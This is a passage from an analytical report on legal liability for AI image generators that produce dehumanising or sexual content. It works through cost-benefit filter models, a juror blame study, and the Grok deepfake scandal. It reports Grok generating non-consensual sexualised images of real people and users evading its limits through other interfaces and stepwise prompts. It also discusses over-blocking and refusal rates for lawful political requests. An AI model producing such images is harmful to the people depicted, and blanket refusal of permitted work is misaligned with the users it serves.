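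The Obama clip would almost certainly break this rule. Xerias called the video satire, but Meta allows satire only if it mocks or criticises the offensive element, or attributes it to someone else in order to do so. A cartoon about a racist who sees Black people as apes might qualify, but the clip simply showed the Obamas as apes. Meta allows people to repost such material to condemn it if their intention is clear.

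Political opinion is not on Meta's list of protected characteristics, so its ban on dehumanising speech does not stop users from portraying a rival party's voters as cockroaches. The ban also excludes attacks on groups described as having committed violent or sexual crimes, so it does not cover a post that calls Muslim murderers vermin. Propagandists often describe their targets as criminals in this way.

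Meta rewrote the policy in January 2025 and renamed it from "hate speech" to "hateful conduct". It kept the ban on comparisons with animals and germs but removed comparisons with faeces, filth and diseases such as cancer from the list of dehumanising speech. It also removed the examples of referring to women as household objects and transgender people as "it". Meta still bans comparisons of Black people to farm equipment, which it classes as a harmful stereotype, and still counts calling a protected group dirty as an insult. In Haslam's terms, Meta kept the rule against animalistic dehumanisation and dropped most of the rule against the mechanistic form. Meta also deleted a sentence saying that hate speech creates intimidation and exclusion and may promote violence offline.

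Meta drew a similar line for its chatbots. In August 2025 Reuters described an internal document that let the chatbots "demean" people because of protected characteristics but not "dehumanize" them. A chatbot could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, but it could not call them "brainless monkeys", according to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*. Meta changed the document's passages on children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman said the company had not revised other passages that Reuters had raised, Global News reported.

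Meta's rule for its chatbot was looser than its rule for Facebook users, who may not make unsupported claims that one race is less intelligent than another. The chatbot could apparently write a paragraph that would break the rules if a user posted it. The distinction also depends on the idea that animal comparisons are a separate and worse kind of attack, which Harriet Over disputes.

### Exceptions for politicians

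X makes exceptions for elected and government officials, whose posts often reach large audiences. In "certain and rare instances", it may leave an official's rule-breaking post up behind a notice because the public has an interest in seeing it. X weighs this interest against the risk and severity of harm, and is more likely to keep a post that is aimed at other officials as part of a public debate or that makes a larger point about someone's public role.

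When Twitter, now X, asked the public about a ban on dehumanising language, many respondents thought that protecting all "identifiable groups" went too far. They wanted to be able to use such language about political groups and hate groups, according to Twitter's *Updating our rules against hateful conduct* (2019).

The argument for X's exception is that voters should know how their leaders talk, and that a deleted post is harder to hold against a politician. But the exception helps the most powerful users, and their followers may take a post more seriously because of who shared it. The European Court of Human Rights held politicians to a stricter standard in *Féret*. Similarly, Meta's policy lets it consider whether a speaker holds a position of authority when it assesses whether an attack on a group's beliefs or institutions could lead to imminent harm.

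## How does each way of dividing liability change what developers do?

A developer that bans hateful pictures still has to decide how much to spend on enforcing the ban. Economists who study liability treat damages partly as a price. A company that must pay for harm has a reason to prevent it whenever prevention costs less than paying. This reasoning supports making AI developers pay for some of the harm their users do. It also shows how making them pay for all of it can leave society worse off than a milder rule would.

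### The cheapest way to avoid the harm

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. In *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, Coleman calls it the most important book in fifty years on the theory of tort, the law of compensation for wrongs.

The user seems to be the cheapest avoider of dehumanising content, because they can prevent the harm by not asking for the picture. *Principles for Product Liability With Application to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes between users' mistakes and their malice. A manufacturer can guard against mistakes with one change, which saves a great many people from having to be constantly careful. Guarding against malice is much harder, because malicious users can look for ways round a safeguard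 after the manufacturer has designed it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly doubts that AI developers are the cheapest avoiders when users break securities law.

The economist Steven Shavell points out in his survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005) that Calabresi's test works best if one party can prevent the accident alone. Often both sides affect the risk, as drivers and pedestrians do, and it is best for both to take some care. Prosecutors will not deter every bigot, so a developer's filter may be worthwhile even though the user could have avoided the harm at no cost.

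Users may also be unable to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) describes someone with assets of $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the possible loss as $30,000, because a court can't collect more, and so will take too little care. A student who posts a rat video is in much the same position, and an anonymous user whom nobody can find has even less reason to fear liability.

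Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, use this problem to argue against broad immunity for platforms. They add that platforms earn money from the attention bad actors attract, and that many victims are not customers, so a platform loses no business by harming them. Automated monitoring has also made prevention more feasible. They write about platforms, but most of this applies to developers too. For example, a mayor whom an AI tool draws as a rat may never have used the tool.

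Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, would replace the cheapest-cost-avoider test for AI altogether and place liability on whoever is best placed to observe and manage risk across the whole system. When a medical AI system contributes to an injury, the doctor may look like the cheapest cost avoider but has no control over how the system works. The proposal builds on Hirschoff and Calabresi's *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972). It suits cases where a doctor relies on a faulty system better than cases where a user asks for rats in headscarves and the system produces them as requested.

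### Developers as gatekeepers

Accountants and lawyers can sometimes prevent their clients' frauds by refusing to work for them. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the law professor Reinier Kraakman asked when the law should make such people liable for misconduct they did not commit but could have stopped. An AI developer is in a similar position because it can refuse prompts for dehumanising pictures.

Kraakman's later overview, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (1998), says this kind of liability is more likely to work when the gatekeeper has more money and expertise than the wrongdoer. A large developer usually does. But when the misconduct is deliberate, much depends on how easily the wrongdoer can get the same service elsewhere. Someone whose request is blocked by one AI tool can try another, or run an open-weight model at home.

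Liability can also discourage a company from looking for problems. Kraakman describes research by Jennifer Arlen, who found that companies liable for all their employees' crimes may monitor employees too little, because the evidence they collect makes a conviction more likely. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, expects tort liability to discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. A developer that counted how often its tool drew minorities as vermin would create evidence that a future claimant could use against it.

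In *Least-Cost Avoidance*, Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa argue that when either of two parties could prevent an accident, but they can't tell which could do so more cheaply, they can't predict whom a court will blame, and both take too little care. The developer of an image generator and the platform where users post its pictures could easily be in this position, since neither knows what prevention costs the other.

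When a small business offers an app built on a developer's model, the law could make either company pay for harm the app causes. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, by De Chiara, Manna and Singh, compares the two options in an economic model of false AI output. It finds that making the business that operates the system liable can be desirable only if this leads the business to monitor the system. Meta's API terms make the small business cover Meta's losses, but this may do little to prevent harm if the business cannot afford to check what its app produces.

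### A million political images

Suppose that a developer's AI tool makes 1,000,000 political images, and that 5,000 of them are dehumanising and do $40 of harm each, or $200,000 in total. The other 995,000 are lawful and harmless. Each of these is worth $0.50 to society, for example by informing or amusing people, and the developer earns $0.05 of that. The developer can install a basic filter, which blocks 80% of the dehumanising images and 1% of the harmless ones, or a strict filter, which blocks 95% and 10%. These figures are invented.

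| | No filter | Basic filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the filter | $0 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Dehumanising images that get through | 5,000 | 1,000 | 250 |
| Harm from those images | $200,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Harmless images blocked | 0 | 9,950 | 99,500 |
| Value of the blocked harmless images | $0 | $4,975 | $49,750 |
| Total cost to society | $200,000 | $74,975 | $109,750 |

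The basic filter is best for society. The strict one prevents another $30,000 of harm, but it costs $20,000 more and blocks a further 89,550 harmless images, worth $44,775.

The developer instead adds up the price of the filter, the revenue it loses on blocked harmless images and whatever share of the harm the law makes it pay for. This assumes that it ignores its revenue from dehumanising images. Lost revenue is $497.50 with the basic filter and $4,975 with the strict one. If the developer pays for half the harm, the basic filter costs it $30,000 for the filter itself, $497.50 in lost revenue and $20,000 for the harm, or $50,497.50 in total.

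| Developer's share of the harm | Its cost with no filter | With the basic filter | With the strict filter | Its cheapest choice | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $30,497.50 | $54,975 | No filter | $200,000 |
| 10% | $20,000 | $34,497.50 | $55,975 | No filter | $200,000 |
| 50% | $100,000 | $50,497.50 | $59,975 | Basic | $74,975 |
| 100% | $200,000 | $70,497.50 | $64,975 | Strict | $109,750 |

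The developer switches from no filter to the basic one when its share of liability reaches about 19%, and from the basic filter to the strict one at about 82%.

American law puts developers of political image tools close to the first row, because the First Amendment defeats most claims over dehumanising content. The AI Act's marking duty doesn't change this, since marking a picture costs the same whether or not it is dehumanising. A rule that makes developers liable for all the harm may still leave them in the second row in practice, because if victims of only a tenth of the harm sue and win, developers pay for only a tenth of it.

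The example also shows why filters can still be worthwhile when users are punished. If prosecutions halved the number of dehumanising requests to 2,500, the basic filter would still prevent $80,000 of harm and cost society $34,975. It would stop being worthwhile only if fewer than about 1,100 such requests remained.

### Why full liability can lead to over-blocking

A developer that pays for all the harm saves $5,522.50 by choosing the strict filter over the basic one, but the strict filter costs society $34,775 more. The developer saves money because it pays for all the harm from the images it lets through but bears only a tenth of the loss from the harmless images it blocks. If it earned more than about 11 cents from each harmless image, instead of 5, it would choose the basic filter.

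Under full liability, the developer could also refuse all political images. It would lose $49,750 in revenue, which is less than the $64,975 that the strict filter costs it. Society would lose harmless images worth $497,500 to avoid $200,000 of harm. Even a developer that paid for only half the harm would save $747.50 by refusing political images, though the cost of recognising political requests would probably cancel that out.

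The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, predicts that companies will respond similarly to libel claims over AI output, by limiting what their tools write, particularly about named people. Companies may fear that juries will side with an injured person against a large corporation, and a trial is expensive even for the winner.

### What a duty of care does

Under a duty of care, a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable precautions, as in the proposal to treat deepfake tools as defective products. Lawyers call this a negligence rule, and they call liability regardless of care "strict liability". If a court decides that reasonable care means installing the basic filter, a developer with no filter must pay for all $200,000 of harm. A developer with the basic filter spends $30,497.50, including lost revenue, and owes nothing for the images that get through. It chooses this option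 because the strict filter would cost $54,975 and giving up political images would cost $49,750.

In Shavell's simplest model, strict liability and negligence both lead to the right amount of care. They give different results for AI image generators because that model leaves out harmless images, whose value goes mostly to people other than the developer.

The drawback is that victims bear the remaining $40,000 of harm. Shavell also points out that a company that does not pay for remaining harm may do too much of the risky activity, which here would mean offering the tool too widely. That is less of a worry here because the developer also receives only a small part of the benefit.

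Under strict liability a court only needs to know how much harm occurred, but under a duty of care it must also work out which precautions were worth taking. For most accidents this is an argument for strict liability. For dehumanising content, however, the harm is the hardest thing to measure, and a rough estimate is less of a problem under a duty of care. In the example, the basic filter is best for society if each dehumanising image does between $8.74 and $86.37 of harm. If the harm was really $40 and a court put it at $20 or $80, the court would still require the right filter under a duty of care, but under strict liability it would award half or twice the right damages.

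The duty of care also works better than strict liability for companies with little money, as Shavell found in the 1986 article. Under strict liability, a start-up with $60,000 to lose, including its revenue from the images, would go bankrupt with any filter or none, because even the cheapest of the three options in the table costs $64,975. It could keep some money only by refusing political images. Under a duty of care, it could buy the basic filter and keep $29,502.50.

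But a developer needs to know what the duty requires. Shavell shows that people often take too much care when courts may make mistakes, because extra care protects them against a wrong verdict. Suppose a court might find the basic filter inadequate and make the developer pay for the remaining $40,000 of harm. The developer will choose the strict filter if it thinks the chance of this is above about 61%. That threshold is lower if it also expects large legal bills. A published standard, such as a code of practice, would reduce this risk.

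### When users move to open-weight models

A filter prevents less harm if the people it turns away make their pictures elsewhere. Suppose half of the dehumanising requests the tool refuses succeed on open-weight models, while the users whose harmless requests it refuses give up. The filter then prevents only half of the dehumanising pictures it refuses to make, but all of the harmless ones.

With the basic filter, 2,000 of the 4,000 blocked images reappear and do $80,000 of harm. This raises the total cost to society from $74,975 to $154,975, which is still less than the $200,000 cost of having no filter. With the strict filter, 2,375 images reappear and do $95,000 of harm, which brings the total to $204,750, slightly more than the cost of having no filter. The basic filter remains worthwhile until about 78% of the blocked dehumanising images reappear.

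The developer's calculation stays the same, because it doesn't pay for pictures that people make with other companies' models. A developer under full liability would still choose the strict filter, even though the filter had become worse for society than doing nothing.

These figures depend on who moves to running a model at home. That takes some effort and suitable hardware, so casual users may not bother. Committed propagandists probably will, and they may make the most harmful pictures. If people with harmless requests also moved, they would recover some of the lost value, and the strict filter would look better.

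Liability could also affect whether developers release open-weight models. If the law held them liable for everything users did with downloaded copies, many would probably stop releasing such models, including to people who want them for coding or research. If the law exempted open-weight models entirely, a developer could avoid liability by releasing its image generator for download instead of running it as a service. A duty of care could require developers to train a model to refuse certain requests before releasing it, although skilled users can often undo that training.

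### How might a jury divide the fault?

The share of damages a developer pays often depends on the share of fault the court assigns to it. In American trials a jury usually decides how to divide the fault, and jurors may want to blame the AI system, which can't pay damages.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (November 2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues ran an experiment to test what happens to that blame. They preregistered it, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. They recruited 199 people in the United States to act as jurors. Each judged two of four invented accidents involving a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

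Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company offering the AI system, the user and the system itself. After the researchers excluded people who did badly on attention checks, 36% of participants put some blame on the system in at least one of their two cases. Participants blamed the system more often when the company had helped cause the harm. The system received some blame in about 40% of the judgments on the manuscript but fewer than 10% of those on the weight-loss plan.

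The researchers then told all the participants that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the blame again. Three participants who had first given the same answer about the leaked manuscript changed it in different ways.

| | Victim | AI company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| New answer: the company takes all the system's blame | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
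| New answer: everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| New answer: the victim and the user take more, the company less | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Nguyen and colleagues use "blame leakage" to mean that the system's blame ends up with the victim or the user. Among the 97 judgments that had blamed the system, leakage occurred in 73% if the company should take on all of the system's blame, and in 27% if everyone's share should grow in proportion. The lower figure is probably fairer, since American courts commonly use proportional shares when one party at fault can't pay. Some of the changes may also be second thoughts, because the study had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing that the AI could not be at fault.

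Even a proportional change could affect whether a developer buys a filter. In the million-image example, suppose the developer has no filter and jurors put 80% of the fault on the users, 12% on the developer and 8% on the AI system. If the developer takes on the system's share, it pays 20% of the harm, or $40,000, so the basic filter would have been cheaper. If the users and developer split the system's share in proportion to their own fault, the developer pays about 13%, or $26,087, and saves money by leaving the filter out.

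### Joint and several liability

Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. Joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole award from any one party at fault.

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a victim who loses $100,000 and is 1% at fault. Defendant A is also 1% at fault, and defendant B, who has much less money, is 98% at fault. Under proportionate liability, A owes $1,000 and the victim must try to get the rest from B. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $99,000 from A. A can then normally ask B for B's share, but bears the loss if B has nothing.

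One proposal would make companies and users jointly and severally liable when they unintentionally cause harm together by offering or using generative AI without reasonable care. This would apply only when nobody can separate the harm each caused. Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions to proportionate liability for some kinds of pollution, and the EU's new Product Liability Directive makes companies jointly and severally liable when several are responsible for the same damage. A 2026 Colorado law on automated decisions instead divides liability between developers and deployers in discrimination cases according to their relative fault.

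The condition about reasonable care strongly affects which filter a developer chooses. Without it, a developer that was partly at fault could have to pay for all the harm whenever nobody could find the users, so it would choose the strict filter or stop generating political images. With it, a developer that installed the basic filter would owe nothing. A careless developer could owe the full $200,000 even if jurors thought it only 13% at fault, so it could no longer save money by relying on jurors to blame someone else.

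Critics of such a rule might worry that jurors would invent some fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. The experiment tested this by explaining different liability rules to participants and letting them see what each division of fault would mean in dollars. Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed a threshold that affected who paid, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. The estimated effect of joint and several liability alone was 0.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about −6 to +8 points, so a modest effect remains possible.

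The proposal would not help if jurors moved the system's blame only to the victim, as they did in 23 of the 97 judgments. Nguyen and colleagues also accept that it could burden smaller companies and slow innovation, but they think stronger reasons to prevent harm would justify these drawbacks.

All four scenarios were accidents, and none involved political speech. The maker of a dehumanising video usually means to degrade its target. Jurors may therefore assign far more of the fault to the user, and less to the developer, than the participants did. They might also be influenced by whether they voted for the politician shown. The proposal covers only unintentional harm, so it would not apply to a user who tried to stir up hatred with a video of rats leaving a mosque.

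## What have companies done when responsibility was put on them?

In theory, a developer will install a filter once harm costs it more than the filter does. xAI's conduct in early 2026 is one test of this, because regulators and courts in several countries demanded that it stop Grok from making sexual images of real people. But the law on such images is fairly clear, especially when they show children, while dehumanising political content is mostly lawful in the United States and often hard to classify elsewhere. A company that gives in to demands to block sexual images might therefore still allow pictures of rats in headscarves.

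### How xAI restricted Grok

On 31 December 2025 Elon Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. Between that day and 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which also counted sexualised images of men and children, put the share at 65%.

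India and France demanded action within days, and Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok for a time. The company responded with three limits.

| Date | New limit | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Only paying users could make images with Grok on X | Paying users could carry on, and the separate Grok app stayed free |
| 14 January | Grok's account on X would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, even for paying users | Grok's app and website |
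| 14 January | X blocked Grok images of real people in bikinis or underwear where they are illegal | Places where they are legal |

Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) immediately pointed out the gap in the first limit, and DW quotes the company's wording for the other two. On 16 January, California's attorney general ordered X and xAI to stop generating explicit images of people without their consent. Thirty-five state attorneys general also asked xAI how it would prevent such images, including pictures of people in bikinis or suggestive poses.

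### What later tests found

Nine Reuters reporters sent Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts between 14 and 16 January, including 17 in which the reporter had said the picture would be used to degrade the person. Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts on 27 and 28 January.

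The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything. With samples this small, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same prompts, so a filter was technically possible. xAI had apparently invested little in one. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

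*Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the campaign group AI Forensics looked at 2,000 Grok conversations on 19 January and found that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. Users could get round the limits on X by using Grok's website or its separate image tool.

The largest study, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), covers Grok's public replies on X from 19 February to 27 March. It collected about two million conversations and analysed the 50,041 in which Grok had made an image that could still be retrieved. A model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for an intimate image of a real person and received one. A human annotator confirmed 1,526 of these, or 3.05% of the conversations analysed. Excluding 57 in which the user claimed to be the person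 shown lowers the share to 2.94%.

The January estimates of 41% and 65% of images are not comparable with the later figure of 3%, because they counted any sexualised image, while Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request about a real person. Their study also did not cover Grok's app or website, where private use continued. The number of images Grok posted on X fell sharply after the first limit, so the problem clearly shrank there, but nobody has measured by how much using a single definition.

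### The Dutch order

A Dutch court went further than the regulators had and ruled against Grok. According to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026), Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that fights online abuse, sued in February. xAI replied that it could not stop all abuse, should not be penalised for what malicious users did, and had already tightened its safeguards in January.

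Offlimits answered with screenshots showing that Grok still produced sexual deepfakes. On 26 March the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X and xAI had failed to show that their measures worked. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, explains that the court held both companies responsible for preventing unlawful output, even though users write the prompts. The court banned them from generating images that undress Dutch residents without their explicit consent and from producing child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands. X may not offer Grok on its platform while people can still use it to make such images.

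The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. Offlimits (2026) argues that the order has worldwide effect because Grok does not check where the people in the pictures live. The Delft study ended the day after the ruling, so it can't show whether the order changed anything.

### What moved xAI?

Bad publicity and official demands arrived in the same fortnight, so their effects are hard to separate. Both January rounds of limits came before California's order and more than two months before the Dutch ruling, so no court forced them. Some of the decline may also have come from users losing interest. No similar platform went without limits, so X can't be compared with one that did.

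The details of the limits are more informative than their timing. A company that blocks a type of picture only where it is illegal is responding to the law rather than to publicity, which doesn't stop at a border. The restriction to paying users looks more like a business decision. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit in which Lefkowitz argued that this restriction made money from the feature without dealing with the risk. X also had a commercial reason to be slow, since its head of product had boasted of record engagement on 6 January.

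xAI has since resisted liability as well as adapted to it. In July it filed its first lawsuit against a user, a South Carolina man who allegedly used Grok to make child sexual abuse material (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). The lawsuit is consistent with Musk's view that the person who writes the prompt should answer for the result.

xAI also challenged a Minnesota law, in force since 1 August, that bans developers and websites from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts. The company argued that the law restricts free speech, and a court at first refused to block it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that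 xAI won on appeal in early October. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports that two Democratic attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies in November.

### What carries over to political pictures

If X follows the same approach with hateful pictures, it might block the video of rats leaving a mosque for users in Germany, where the video is probably illegal, and leave it available in the United States. An appeals court has blocked Minnesota's law, which covers only realistic intimate images, and this suggests that American lawmakers could not easily demand more.

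The technical problem carries over to dehumanising political images. X's rule named bikinis, and by late January Grok was largely ignoring bikini requests but still putting women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. In the Delft study, 54% of the confirmed cases involved a change to a sexualised outfit such as a bunny suit, while only 5% involved a change to swimwear. Many users worked in small steps, such as opening a shirt or changing a pose, and three quarters of the cases combined at least two kinds of request. Someone who wanted the Obamas as apes could similarly ask for fur, then a different jaw, then a jungle. A filter would have to check the whole conversation and the pictures in it, because checking each prompt separately would miss this.

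Nine of the 839 users behind the confirmed cases accounted for a fifth of the cases. If political abuse is as concentrated, closing a few accounts could remove a good deal of it, at least until their owners opened new ones. But X can close an account over a lawful picture only if its own rules forbid the picture.

Fontana and colleagues also found politicians among the targets in their sample, and one request followed an earlier one to put Donald Trump in a gothic bunny costume. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Labour MP Jess Asato has asked the court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok after it produced sexualised images of her. A win would give a politician power over how a developer designs its tool, but the court could rule in her favour without deciding anything about non-sexual mockery.

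### Changes to political images and answers

OpenAI changed its video app, Sora, in response to content that was much closer to dehumanising. Soon after the app launched in autumn 2025, users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr., including some in which he made monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech. In October, OpenAI paused videos of King at his estate's request and let representatives of other recently deceased public figures ask for the same. Much of the trouble concerned dead people because Sora already required consent from living people.

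Publicity and a private complaint seem to have driven this change, since no regulator had acted and the estate had not sued. The law may also have mattered. King's heirs won a 1982 case in Georgia over unauthorised plastic busts of him, so OpenAI had reason to take their request seriously. The family of a less famous person would have had less influence.

Restrictions on images of candidates are harder to attribute to legal pressure. Midjourney blocked pictures of Joe Biden and Trump in 2024, within weeks of a campaign group's test. In the month before that year's US election, ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates, by OpenAI's estimate. In March 2025 the company released a new image generator that allowed images of adult public figures, who could opt out. The First Amendment had not changed, but the election had passed, and OpenAI said it wanted to move away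 from blanket refusals.

Google's Gemini chatbot began refusing many election questions in early 2024, shortly after an Indian minister accused it of breaking the law with an answer about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Google had announced the policy in December 2023, two months before the dispute, so the cause was more likely fear of embarrassment in a year with many elections. The dispute may still have made Google apply the policy more widely. Advertisers played no visible part in these decisions.

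### Germany's Network Enforcement Act

Platforms have a longer record of responding to such responsibility than AI developers. From January 2018, Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) allowed fines of up to €50 million for social networks with more than two million users. The fines applied to systemic failures to delete illegal content, according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Germany's NetzDG* (2019), so a company did not risk a fine for a single wrong decision.

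In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) measured the law's effects. For most of their results, they compared groups the law should have affected strongly with groups it should have affected less, before and after it took effect. They measured hatefulness with Google software that gives each tweet a "toxicity" score, roughly the share of people who would find it offensive.

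| Outcome | Comparison | Change after the law |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of tweets about refugees | The quarter of users with the most toxic earlier tweets, against other users | 19% lower |
| Toxicity of tweets about refugees | Followers of the far-right AfD, against other users | About 5% lower |
| Number of people using the platforms | Regulated and unregulated platforms, in Germany and in other countries | 8.1% higher |
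| Attacks on refugees | Towns with more AfD followers on Facebook, against towns with fewer | 1% fewer for each standard deviation more followers per head |
| All hate crimes | Germany, against a weighted mix of 21 other countries | About 250 fewer a year |

The comparisons assume that both groups would have followed the same trend without the law. Towns with many and few AfD followers did follow similar trends before it, which supports the finding on attacks. The tweet results are harder to interpret because researchers could collect only tweets that had not been deleted. Part of the fall therefore reflects deletion, and part may reflect people writing less hateful posts.

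Jiménez Durán and colleagues found no sign that social media users' attitudes to refugees had improved. Attacks with several perpetrators fell twice as much as attacks with one, which suggests that the law made it harder to organise violence online. If so, deleting posts that help people gather may prevent more violence than deleting degrading pictures. The study is therefore weaker evidence about AI-made cartoons, although such a cartoon could also advertise a gathering.

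### Did platforms delete lawful posts?

Critics predicted that NetzDG would cause over-blocking, but the companies do not appear to have deleted everything users complained about. According to their first reports, for the first half of 2018, Facebook removed about 21% of the items reported under the law, YouTube 27% and Twitter 11%. These rates don't show how many of the deleted posts were lawful, or how many posts the companies removed under their own rules before anyone invoked the law.

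In 2024 the campaign group The Future of Free Speech had lawyers assess comments that had disappeared from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in three countries. About 99% of those in the German samples were lawful. But outsiders can't tell whether the platform, the page's owner or the writer deleted a comment. The project also had no sample from before 2018, so it can't show that Germany's NetzDG law caused the deletions. Platforms have always been free to remove lawful insults and spam.

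Jiménez Durán and colleagues found no increase in talk about censorship and no retreat from controversial political subjects. They accept that a full assessment would have to include any loss of free speech, which is harder to measure.

### What happened after FOSTA

The United States tried something closer to full liability in 2018, when Congress passed FOSTA. The law removed some of Section 230's protection in cases involving sex trafficking and made it a crime to run a website to promote or facilitate prostitution. Craigslist closed its American personal ads within days of the Senate vote, before the president signed the bill. It told users that "any tool or service can be misused" and that it did not want to put its other services at risk.

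Craigslist clearly closed its personal ads because of FOSTA, given the timing and the company's own explanation. Most people who had placed those ads were looking for a date, and they lost the service just as the traffickers did. A company that made its image generator refuse every political request would also be cutting off legitimate users to avoid liability.

Backpage, the best-known site to close that spring, carried many sex advertisements. Federal agents seized it five days before FOSTA came into force, and prosecutors relied on older laws. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that prosecutors had used FOSTA's new crime only once. It also found that sites had moved abroad, which made investigations harder. A strict rule for AI developers could similarly push some users towards open-weight models.

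### How often do models refuse political requests?

Grok's record gives little sign of over-blocking. Its rivals' refusals in the Reuters test don't show any either, because the reporters sent no acceptable requests for comparison. OpenAI's figure of 250,000 blocked images of candidates doesn't separate satire from deception, so it doesn't show over-blocking either.

In November 2025, Anthropic published a test that gave several companies' models pairs of requests on 150 political topics, asking for the same help from opposing sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about 3% of the requests, Claude Opus 4.1 about 5%, Meta's Llama 4 about 9% and Grok 4 almost none. Anthropic designed the test and graded its own models, and some refusals may have been justified.

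All three companies work under the same American law, so the gap between Grok and Llama must come mainly from their developers' choices. The requests were for text such as arguments and essays, and filters on images could be far stricter than these figures suggest. For example, a model that readily writes a speech against immigration might still refuse to draw a mayor as a rat.
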